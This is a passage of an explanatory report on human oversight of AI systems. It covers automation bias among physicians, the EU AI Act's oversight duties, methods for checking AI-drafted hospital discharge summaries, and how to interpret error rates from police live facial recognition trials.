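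In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had all taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT available if they wanted them. One group received recommendations free of errors. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 doctors enrolled, and the assessors who graded the answers did not know which group each doctor was in. The doctors who received the faulty advice scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the others. Only half of their recommendations contained errors, so the loss in those cases was probably about twice the average gap.

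The result is troubling because these doctors had training and were free to ignore the advice. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have done better without it. The trial also had errors in half of the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Doctors who saw errors that often at work might become suspicious, while those who saw one a month would have little reason to stay alert.

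Reviewers can reject correct AI outputs as well as accept wrong ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes studies in which physicians dismissed accurate AI suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not fix both problems, because they would reject more outputs of every kind, including accurate ones.

Green concludes that oversight policies do harm by making weak algorithms look safe. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using any tool so unreliable that staff must regularly override it. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human check works, and then have the public review and approve the plan. This process suits a police force better than a private hospital, which does not answer to voters. A hospital's safety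 committee could still ask for the same evidence, though few suppliers would find it easy to provide.

### The dispute over reviewing everything

Hospital executives at Penn and Stanford have called universal review unsustainable. Poursoltan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego write that reviewing every reply from a voice or chat agent before it reaches the patient may not be feasible, because nobody from the clinical team is present in each conversation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants regulators to depend less on individual clinicians. It also cites a survey in which two thirds of health professionals said they used AI at work and many asked for more oversight of it, though they may want others to provide it.

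Some critics argue that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone at a task, adding a doctor tends to make the result worse. Their case, reported in Medical Economics, an American magazine for physicians, draws on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can beat doctors who have access to the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, but adds that such tests do not capture the breadth or depth of clinical practice. That caveat is fair, because a test case gives everyone the same written facts, whereas a safe discharge may depend on something nobody wrote down, such as whether the patient's daughter can visit every day.

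The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software should assist physicians, and the American College of Physicians wants AI to complement clinicians' decision-making and never supplant it. Patients interviewed for *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* frequently asked for a person in the loop, both to improve the algorithm's accuracy and to deal with the consequences of false alarms and missed relapses. They also wanted a way to tell the system that it was wrong about them, which a doctor's signature alone would not provide. Patients leaving a surgical ward might have different priorities.

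The two sides are partly addressing different issues, since the College is concerned with who makes clinical decisions and the executives with workload. A hospital can respect the College's position without asking a physician to read every appointment reminder, but a shortage of staff time does not make unchecked letters safe. It seems reasonable to set the amount of review by how bad an error would be and whether anyone could reverse it in time. By that standard, a summary that stops a blood thinner needs a doctor's full attention, even if the hospital has to leave many routine messages unread to make time for it.

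### Ways to check without approving every output

In **sampling**, staff closely examine a random selection of outputs and leave the rest. Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 AI-drafted letters a month, 2% of them with a serious error, and a pharmacist checks 100 at random. She will find two bad letters on average, and has about a 13% chance of finding none. The other 38 or so bad letters reach GPs unchecked. Sampling therefore helps staff estimate the error rate and notice when it rises, but gives almost no protection to any particular patient. Unlike universal sign-off, it lets the pharmacist spend twenty minutes on each letter she checks.

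**Escalation by uncertainty.** The system handles cases in which its uncertainty is low and passes the others to a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a version called conformal prediction, in which the system returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set holds one answer, the system proceeds, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they chose from such a set. The method suits choices between fixed options, such as diagnosis codes, better than free text. It also fails when the system assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. For example, if a model left out a restart date and its measured uncertainty stayed low, the case would not be passed to a person.

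A second person can repeat the check. Suppose each of two operators wrongly confirms one false alert in five. If they work independently, both will wrongly confirm only one in 25, but if the second knows the first's answer and tends to agree with it, the rate stays close to one in five. Requiring both to confirm a match also means missing more suspects. If each independently rejects one correct match in ten, the pair will lose almost one in five. For discharge summaries, having two people read the same draft does little to catch omissions, because the fact is missing for both readers. It helps more if one of them goes through the patient's record before seeing the draft. Green discusses having a person form a judgement before the machine offers one, as do Sterz and colleagues. There is some evidence that this reduces overreliance, though people like such systems less.

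**Outcome monitoring.** The hospital or police force can track outcomes such as readmissions, medication errors that GPs report, or stops of the wrong person. This measures what matters, but it comes too late for the first people harmed, and the figures are easy to misread. Poursoltan and colleagues explain why a successful programme can make its model look worse. If nurses call the patients with the highest risk scores and keep them well, fewer of those patients return to hospital, so the scores look wrong. To separate the effect of the calls from a decline in the model, the hospital needs a comparison group, ideally chosen at random.

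The software automatically records how often doctors edit the drafts, but Poursoltan and colleagues warn that few edits may mean either accurate drafts or inattentive doctors. Human corrections can also be wrong. In one study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human reviewers turned out to be human errors. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend that someone adjudicate the disagreements. A hospital can also test the tool with its drafts hidden from staff, as Po and colleagues want for their readmission score. The hospital could then learn how often drafts omit a restart date before any patient depended on a draft.

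None of these methods replaces the others. Sampling would probably have shown that the drafting tool tended to drop restart dates, and a rule about the layout of the medicines list could then have fixed the problem for later patients. But the woman with the ulcer would still have needed someone to read her notes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 covers the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires developers to build them so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to do five things:

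- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) also requires deployers, such as hospitals and police forces, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, this means a hospital must designate qualified staff for each high-risk system and let them adapt it or switch it off.

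Sterz and colleagues find that the list in Article 14 covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control fairly well but barely addresses intentions. They also note that it mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. This matters for discharge summaries because a doctor who does not know which notes the model received cannot guess what it might have left out. The duty on automation bias also looks weak. In Qazi's trial, faulty advice lowered the doctors' scores even though they had been trained in the critical use of AI.

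Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are important because a second operator adds little by agreeing with the first. The rule does not cover software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks a door.

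At the railway station, the two-person rule would have required a second operator to compare the faces before officers stopped the passer-by. But the rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies only where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. The exception is therefore available in settings where a false match can lead to a search or an arrest. The argument for it is that a wanted person may be gone before a second operator has looked. That argument is stronger for live facial recognition than for searches of old footage, where an investigator usually has time to ask a colleague.

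None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) sets out the new dates:

| Duties apply from | Systems covered | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Biometric identification, certain law enforcement tools |
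| 2 August 2028 | Systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | AI in certain medical devices |

The two-person rule therefore starts on the earlier date. Annex III lists particular uses, so a tool is not high-risk just because police officers use it. Likewise, hospital software falls under the 2028 date only if it counts as a medical device or part of one, which is hard to determine for programs that draft discharge summaries.

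*The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates rather than tying them to the completion of technical standards, so developers should not expect another delay. A high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards, and this test applies to each type and model as a whole. Systems meant for public authorities must comply even without such a change. Under the Act, a private security firm could therefore keep using a face recognition model from 2027 for years without a second person checking its matches, while a police force using the same model would eventually have to comply.

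## How clinicians can check AI-written discharge documents

A doctor who checks a draft discharge summary is looking for three kinds of error. A hallucination is a statement with no basis in the patient's record. An inaccuracy has a basis there but gets it wrong, such as the wrong dose of a drug the patient really takes. An omission leaves out something the next clinician needs to know. The doctor can find hallucinations and inaccuracies by looking up each statement in the draft against the record. This won't uncover omissions, so she also has to start from the record, or from her own knowledge of the patient, and check that the draft includes the important facts.

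### Checking from the draft and from the record

Checking a statement against the patient's notes can be quick. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' records. One summary described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could have led a physician towards the wrong treatment. Anyone who opened the right note would have seen the mistake. They would also have caught the error in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, where a summary included follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that was not in the original note.

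Tracing a statement to its source does not catch some errors. Two of the emergency department summaries presented an interim plan as the final one. One gave the plan from a shift handover, which was for more tests and psychiatric advice, when the final plan was "safe for discharge". A doctor checking that summary would find the handover plan in the notes, and would also need to check whether a later note had replaced it.

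Invented reasons are even harder to detect. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a simulated patient whose dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, went up because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The AI summary gave worsening diabetes as the reason, although nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show this. The increase was real and the stated reason was medically plausible, so the reviewer had to go through the full record to discover that the reason was false.

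Finding omissions takes far more reading than checking what the draft says. Researchers at the University of California San Francisco tested AI drafts on hospital stays of three to six days and excluded patients whose notes exceeded 31,000 tokens, or roughly 23,000 English words. Notes of that length would take about an hour and a half to read at 250 words a minute. Doctors could not spare that long for each patient, so they mostly find omissions by remembering the patient or knowing which notes to open.

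A fact can also be lost before the model writes anything. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafting tool built by a team at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. After the first round of tests, the team removed some nursing notes and ward-meeting records from the tool's input because the doctors considered them less useful for a discharge summary. This is a sensible way to reduce clutter, but a fact that only a nurse had recorded, such as that a patient could not open her tablet bottles, might never reach the model.

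*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model at University Medical Centre Groningen, in the Netherlands, received laboratory results and scan findings only if someone had written them into the notes. Hospitals should therefore give doctors a plain list of the records their drafting tool receives, so that if the list doesn't include the laboratory system, for example, doctors can check there first.

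### How often the drafts are wrong

The UCSF team made the most detailed comparison of errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), Williams, Subramanian and colleagues randomly selected 100 hospital stays and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write the narrative part of each summary from the notes. Two hospital physicians then separately compared the AI's version and the original physician's version with the full notes, without knowing which was which. A third person merged their lists of errors.

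| Average errors per summary | AI | Physician |
|---|---:|---:|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

Omissions made up 60% of the errors in the AI drafts, which had about twice as many omissions as the physicians' summaries. The two groups did not differ significantly in hallucinations, which is surprising because much of the public worry about language models concerns invented facts. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, since a doctor can include something she knows but never wrote in the notes.

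Reviewers also scored the potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 1 stands for distress or inconvenience and 4 for possible permanent harm. Individual errors by the AI and by physicians had about the same potential for harm. Whole summaries averaged 0.84 for the AI and 0.36 for physicians, probably because the AI's had more errors. Both averages are low, but eleven individual errors scored 4 or more, six by the AI and five by physicians. Ten of the eleven were omissions, so a doctor who has time for only one kind of check should look for missing facts.

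The sample was fairly easy because the researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties or had very long notes, and a model has more to leave out when a stay is complicated. But newer models have replaced the one they tested and may make fewer mistakes.

The Dutch study also found AI text less complete. Mehri and colleagues had pairs of clinicians rate 292 AI summaries alongside the physicians' own, without knowing which was which. Both reviewers in a pair said they would trust the physician's version for routine use in 95.5% of cases and the AI's version in 85.3%. The two versions scored about the same for correctness, and the AI's was more concise. Shortening a summary means leaving something out, however, and the model may leave out facts the GP needs.

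A larger evaluation by Imperial College London, by contrast, favored the AI summaries. It used 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary written by a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, and half with the clinician's original. Imperial reports that twelve doctors, who did not know the source of each summary, would have signed 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also rated the AI summaries as more complete and less likely to contain potentially harmful gaps or mistakes.

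The quality of the human-written summaries probably explains much of this difference. Imperial's doctors would have sent back nearly a third of their colleagues' summaries, while the Dutch reviewers trusted almost all of the human-written ones they read. The questions differed, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but an AI draft will compare better with a hurried letter than with a careful one. Hospitals should therefore measure the quality of their own letters before judging whether a drafting tool will help.

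Imperial's headline figure also measures doctors' willingness to sign the summaries. This helps predict whether doctors will accept the tool, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because doctors sometimes sign summaries that contain errors. Imperial found incorrect information in some AI summaries and concluded that doctors must review them before accepting them.

### The Stanford pilot

The UCSF, Dutch and Imperial studies assessed summaries outside patient care, but Stanford tested a tool called MedAgentBrief on a working ward from August to October 2025. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) had presented the workflow and a framework for evaluating the factual accuracy of clinical summaries. Each night the tool drafted a summary of every patient's stay, revised it against the notes in date order, and added citations. The 11 physicians on the unit received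 the drafts by email and could use or ignore them.

Physicians used the AI text in 219 (57%) of 384 discharges over ten weeks. They gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 would have had no potential for harm even if sent unedited. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators examined it and concluded that it posed no risk.

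According to TechTarget, most of the omissions involved plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, or details that the draft mentioned without enough emphasis. The researchers said that physicians could identify these omissions during review and that the omissions did not alter immediate management. This is reassuring about the days around discharge. However, the apixaban in the constructed case was also treatment for a long-term condition, and leaving out its restart date caused no harm until weeks later.

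The feedback was mainly on drafts that physicians found good enough to use. They commented on 40% of those but only 7% of the drafts they didn't use. If they rejected some drafts because the text was poor, the figures leave out most of the worst examples. The physicians also knew these patients, while a doctor covering for a colleague might not.

The pilot found no significant time saving. Among the seven physicians with earlier data, the typical time spent on a summary fell from 10.7 to 7.8 minutes, but this difference could be due to chance, and two of the seven became slower. More than 65% of physicians believed they were saving time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the typical summary had taken before the pilot. Average burnout scores did improve, which fits the researchers' view that editing a draft is less tiring than writing from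 scratch. However, the pilot had only 11 physicians and no control group, so the improvement could have had other causes.

### Why reported errors are a minimum

When a physician reports an omission in 25 of 100 summaries, the other 75 may be complete or may have omissions the physician missed. If the reports are correct, the true omission rate among those 100 summaries is at least 25%.

If two reviewers independently check the same batch of summaries, clinicians can estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors. If she found about half of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. This method assumes that every error is equally easy to spot. The estimate will usually be too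 low for omissions, because some, such as a missing restart date that is buried in a specialist's note, are hard for both reviewers to find.

### What doctors miss when they review

Editing does not remove all the errors from AI-written summaries. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) discusses an experiment by Small and colleagues in which ten resident physicians edited AI and human accounts of 100 hospital stays. The residents had ten minutes to review each record and three to edit the text. The AI versions needed fewer changes and were more complete after editing, but they still contained more invented statements than the human ones. Subramanian and Rosner suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too short to detect subtle errors. In practice, a doctor finishing a colleague's paperwork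 may well have less time than that.

Editing can make a draft less complete. In a study of emergency department notes at a South Korean hospital, reported by the urgent care journal JUCM, the AI's unedited drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, while physician-edited versions scored 4.23. The drop is small, and the edited notes still scored higher than notes written entirely by hand, at 4.03. Presumably some physicians cut material that the raters considered useful.

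These studies did not plant errors, so nobody knew in advance how many there were to find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues planted errors, though it tested images rather than text. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

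| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages don't apply to discharge summaries, because a doctor can compare a dose in a draft with the medicines chart, whereas the radiologists had to rely on judgement and had no record of the answer. That should make inaccuracies and hallucinations easier to catch, if she opens the chart. Omissions could be harder to catch than a wrong mammogram category, because there is no false claim to make her suspicious. Experience probably has a similar effect in both tasks. It helped the radiologists considerably, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. A hospital would therefore be unwise to assume that having a consultant sign the summary solves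 the problem.

A clinician may open the chart and still miss an error in the document. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes people who accepted a computer's mistake even after looking at information that exposed it, an effect called "looking but not seeing". Records of which documents a doctor opened before signing can therefore show that she skipped the check, but not that she did it.

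### A calculation for 1,000 drafts

The number of errors that reach the GP depends on how many the drafts contain and how many the doctor misses. At the rates Stanford's physicians reported, 1,000 drafts would include 250 with an omission, 200 with an inaccuracy and 20 with a hallucination. If each affected draft has one error of each kind reported in it, the drafts would contain 470 errors.

No study has measured how often doctors miss each kind of error in discharge drafts under normal working conditions, so we assume that the reviewing doctor misses 60% of omissions and 30% of other errors. We also assume that a checklist for medicines and follow-up would cut the miss rate for omissions to 30%, and that links to the sources would cut the rate for other errors to 10%.

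| How the doctor checks | Omissions missed | Inaccuracies missed | Hallucinations missed | Errors reaching the GP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads and edits the draft | 150 | 60 | 6 | 216 |
| Also uses source links | 150 | 20 | 2 | 172 |
| Also uses a checklist | 75 | 60 | 6 | 141 |
| Uses both | 75 | 20 | 2 | 97 |

In this example, the checklist prevents more errors than the links because omissions are the most common error and the one the doctor is most likely to miss. The links still remove two thirds of the inaccuracies and hallucinations that get past her, and they would prevent more errors than the checklist if a drafting tool often invented facts and left little out.

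Most of the 216 errors would do no harm. In the UCSF study, about 2% of the AI's errors had the potential for permanent harm or worse, and at that rate 216 errors would include four or five such cases. Doctors' own letters also contain errors, so using AI would not increase the number of such cases by the full four or five.

However, the starting figures are probably too low. If Stanford's physicians also missed 60% of omissions, the 250 they noticed would be 40% of a true total of 625. The doctor in the example would miss 375 omissions instead of 150.

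### Links from each sentence to its source

The simplest aid is a link from each statement in the draft to its source note. A doctor who sees "apixaban stopped on admission because of bleeding" can click and read the entry. Small and colleagues had their tool's supplier add such links, which Subramanian and Rosner consider a key feature for busy clinicians. In a pilot described in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians who relied on linked summaries of heart failure patients' records often finished their review tasks faster without losing accuracy.

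Links work well for catching inaccuracies. They also expose a hallucination if the link leads nowhere or to an unrelated note. But a row of links can make a draft look verified before anyone has clicked on them, and a link to a real but outdated plan would lead the doctor to text that agrees with the draft. The apixaban sentence is supported by the admission note it links to, but the restart date is in the specialist's note, which no sentence in the draft links to.

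A hospital could make links more useful by also highlighting the notes that no sentence in the draft cites. Most of these notes would be routine, so the doctor would need a filter, perhaps one that shows only entries by specialists and changes to medicines. In the apixaban case, that filter would have shown the right note.

### Automated fact-checking

Software can also check claims against the patient's record. VeriFact, a research system, splits AI-written text into single claims, searches the record for passages relevant to each one, and has a language model judge whether the record supports the claim. A doctor could then review the few claims judged unsupported instead of checking all of them.

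The sentence "Mrs A was treated for pneumonia and went home on amoxicillin for five days" contains at least four claims: the diagnosis, the treatment, the drug and its duration. If the record gives seven days, a good checker will flag only the duration. A single source link for the whole sentence is less precise, because it might lead to a note that confirms the pneumonia but doesn't mention the duration.

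The checker may retrieve the wrong passage or misread the right one. Misreading is especially worrying if the same model both writes and checks the document, because it may misread an ambiguous note the same way both times. If the record itself is wrong, the checker will confirm the mistake. It may also flag true statements that are missing from the notes, such as something the patient's son told the doctor in the corridor.

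Checking a draft's claims against the patient's record can't reveal omissions, however accurate the checker becomes. To find omissions, someone has to decide which facts a summary must contain. Software can then look for each fact in the draft. Clinicians could list these facts for each common condition, but they would still have to anticipate what matters for an unusual patient.

### A rule-based checker

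A design called Planner–Auditor builds part of that list into the software. The Planner, which uses GPT-4o-mini, writes a discharge plan from the patient's record. The Auditor, an ordinary program with fixed rules, checks whether the plan includes at least one item in each of four categories: follow-up appointments, medicines, patient education and symptoms to monitor. If a category is missing, the Auditor records a failure. In one version, the system can also revise its plan before returning it.

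The developers tested the design on the records of 50 past patients. Without rewriting, only 32% of plans covered all four categories. Nearly all included follow-up, but only 54% included patient education, and 54% included monitoring. With rewriting, 86% of plans were complete, and each took about 20 seconds instead of 17. The system also stored some of the plans that failed. When it retried seven of these, it covered every category, but seven cases are too few to establish much.

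The Planner gave each plan a confidence score, but doctors who checked only the low-confidence plans would have missed every incomplete plan produced without rewriting. All 33 of those plans had a confidence of at least 0.8. Rewriting made the plans much more complete, yet average confidence fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.86.

Because the Auditor uses fixed rules, fluent writing doesn't affect its results, and it gives the same plan the same result every time. But it only tests whether a category is present. A plan that told the woman with the ulcer to take paracetamol but didn't mention apixaban would pass the medicines check, and so would a plan with the wrong dose. The 86% therefore measures coverage, and the developers did not test whether the plans were medically right.

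### Checklists for medicines and follow-up

A stricter rule would automate part of medicines reconciliation. Hospitals usually hold medicines as structured data, with a separate entry for each drug, so a simple program can compare the admission and discharge lists and flag every difference that the summary needs to explain. The doctor or pharmacist would answer the following questions from the medicines chart and the specialists' notes, without relying on the draft:

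- Has the hospital continued, changed or stopped each medicine the patient took before admission, and why?
- If it stopped a medicine, when should the patient restart it, or should she never restart it?
- When should she stop each new medicine, and does it need blood tests?
- Which test results are still outstanding, and who will act on them?
- Which appointments has the hospital booked, and which must the GP or patient arrange?
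- What are the doctors still unsure about?

Asking the second question would have exposed the apixaban error. The program could not have found the restart date, which was in free text, but it would have flagged apixaban as missing from the discharge list. The last question covers the diagnostic doubts that Stanford's drafts tended to lose, which comparing medicines lists would not reveal.

The heart failure project took a similar approach to writing summaries. It had the model search the record for each item on a fixed list of things that matter for managing the disease, instead of asking for a general summary. This makes it harder for the model to skip a standard item, but each disease needs its own list, and a patient with heart failure, diabetes and a new cancer may need three lists.

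Checklists miss whatever the people who wrote them didn't foresee. They also lose much of their value when staff tick the boxes from habit, or when the drafting tool fills them in from the same notes it used for the draft. A fact missing from those notes would then be missing from both the draft and the checklist, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the draft is complete.

The order of work also matters. Before reading the draft, a doctor can open the medicines lists and the latest specialist notes and write down the two or three things the GP must know. She can then search the draft for them and use the links to check the statements where a small mistake would matter most, such as doses, dates, the side of the body, and words like "no" and "severe". This takes longer than reading the draft for sense, but much less time than reading the whole record.

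### Auditing a sample

An auditor who samples letters has to compare them with the record, since a letter with a missing restart date looks complete by itself. Besides the random sample, a hospital could separately sample letters for patients on blood thinners or insulin, for whom a missing instruction is more dangerous, and report those results separately.

The main obstacle to checking these documents is time. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* describes how clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital, in north-west England, assessed 1,876 discharge summaries on up to 38 points each. The assessments took some 268 hours in total, or about 8 minutes and 35 seconds each, which is longer than Stanford's physicians typically spent on a whole summary with the AI's help.

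The Salford researchers therefore examined whether language models could take over some of the grading. They concentrated on three fields, each of which clinicians had rated poor, good or perfect: actions for the GP, changes to medicines, and advice for patients and carers. Automated grading could make it practical to monitor many more letters, and the researchers had another 107,000 on which to test this. Clinicians would still need to compare some letters with the record, because a letter can be clear and complete but give the wrong dose.

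### Planting errors to measure the check

A hospital can plant known errors in the drafts to measure how many its doctors miss. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags to see whether screeners respond.

In a hospital, the software could occasionally change a dose in a draft, or delete a correct line to create an omission. If the doctor tried to sign without fixing the error, the software would reveal it and restore the right text before the letter went out. If doctors missed 30 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 22% and 40%, a far better estimate than the assumed figures in the calculation above. The hospital should count omissions and inaccuracies separately, because a single average could hide that doctors were catching wrong doses but overlooking missing dates.

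Planting errors in live letters is dangerous because a software fault could send a planted error to a GP. Testing doctors on copies of old cases would be safer, but they would know it was an exercise and would probably check more carefully than usual. A hospital might start with old cases and move to live drafts only after proving that the software reliably removes the errors it plants.

Planting errors in drafts is also easier to justify as a way to measure how many errors doctors miss than as a way to train them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that exposing people to a system's failures, teaching them about automation bias and prompting them to verify had all done little to reduce the bias. If doctors miss many of the planted errors, the hospital will therefore probably gain more from giving them extra time, adding a medicines check or fixing the drafting tool than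 from reminding them to be careful.

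## How operators and officers can check automated alerts

A police operator usually has to judge an alert from only two photographs or a few seconds of video or sound. Knowing how often similar alerts are wrong would help, but the accuracy figures that police forces publish often measure something else.

### What an error rate measures

Western Australia's police trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. They parked a marked van with cameras at 43 locations and compared passing faces with a watchlist of around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. The interim figures below come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* and the final ones from Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The last row is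 calculated by division.

| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of scans | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police report false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which was about one in 153,000. That figure is useful to a passer-by who is not on the watchlist. Operators see only the faces that trigger alerts, so the share of alerts that were wrong, about one in 32, is more useful to them. This share is a rough estimate because it rests on only nine errors. For the same system in the same conditions, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6% and 5.8%.

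Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants a third measure, the share of arrested people who are not convicted. Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad* (2026) reports his argument that nobody will know the error rate until the cases of the 122 people arrested have gone through court, and that it would be 50% if half of them were not convicted. He is right to object to using the number of scans as the denominator, but court outcomes don't measure the accuracy of face matches, because a court may acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly.

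None of these measures counts the people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert. The police say they set a conservative threshold to reduce wrong alerts, which will also have increased misses. To measure misses, a force could add volunteers to the watchlist, have them walk past the van and count how many the system fails to flag.

### Why the share of wrong alerts changes from place to place

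The Western Australian system raised about one false alarm per 150,000 faces, compared with one per thousand in the first section's invented example. But its alerts were reliable partly because many people on the watchlist walked past the van. If the police scanned the same number of faces in places where fewer such people go, and the system raised nine false alarms again, a larger share of its alerts would be false.

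| Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 283 (the actual trial) | 9 | 3% |
| 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% |

The software is equally accurate in every row, but an operator who learned to trust alerts in the city centre would be badly wrong to trust them as much in the setting in the last row.

Something like this may have happened at the Perth Royal Show, where police scanned 223,749 faces and received 15 alerts. That is about one alert per 15,000 faces, compared with one per 4,700 across the trial. At the trial's average false alarm rate, the scans at the show would produce one or two false alerts, or about a tenth of the 15, though the actual number could easily have been zero or three.

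London's Metropolitan Police reports better results. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so fewer than one in 200 was wrong. In a later pilot in Croydon, south London, staff watched fixed cameras remotely while other officers waited in the street, and the force reported one false alert from almost half a million faces. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, points out that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim.

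Early results in London were far worse. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's first trials and published an independent report on them in 2019. They analysed 42 alerts, of which operators rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Officers stopped 22 of the people in the accepted alerts, and the other 4 disappeared into the crowd. Of those stopped, 14 were the wrong person and 8 were the right one, so only 19% of the 42 alerts were confirmed as correct. The force instead divided its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

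Those figures are also a rare measurement of how well people check alerts. If all 16 alerts that the operators rejected really were wrong, the operators caught 16 of 30 known errors, or just over half. Nobody checked those 16 people's identities, so the operators can't have been sure. Nearly two thirds of the people whom officers stopped after a human had approved the match were the wrong people. Face recognition software has improved a great deal since 2019, but human operators have not become better at comparing faces.

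Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* describes a study by Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li, who argue that the London trials closely resembled active police operations and had real legal consequences for anyone who triggered an alert.

### The checks in order

The Western Australian police say that an alert is "not, by itself, grounds to arrest or exercise powers". An officer must first check it, considering how alike the two images are, the similarity score, and conditions such as poor light. Three checks are possible between an alert and an arrest, and each can resolve a different question.

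**The operator compares the images** to judge whether the two faces could belong to the same person. It helps to look for differences first, because one clear difference in a feature that rarely changes, such as a scar or the shape of an ear, can rule out a match, while similarities alone cannot prove one. She should also check that the watchlist entry is current. A court may have withdrawn the warrant since the list was compiled, in which case even a perfect match would give officers no reason to stop the person.

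**The officer in the street checks whether the person is the one named on the list.** An officer learns more by asking "What's your name and date of birth?" than by asking "Are you Daniel Price?", because a nervous stranger can answer the second question wrongly and the real Daniel Price can say no. A bank card, a driving licence or a call to someone who knows the person may then settle who they are.

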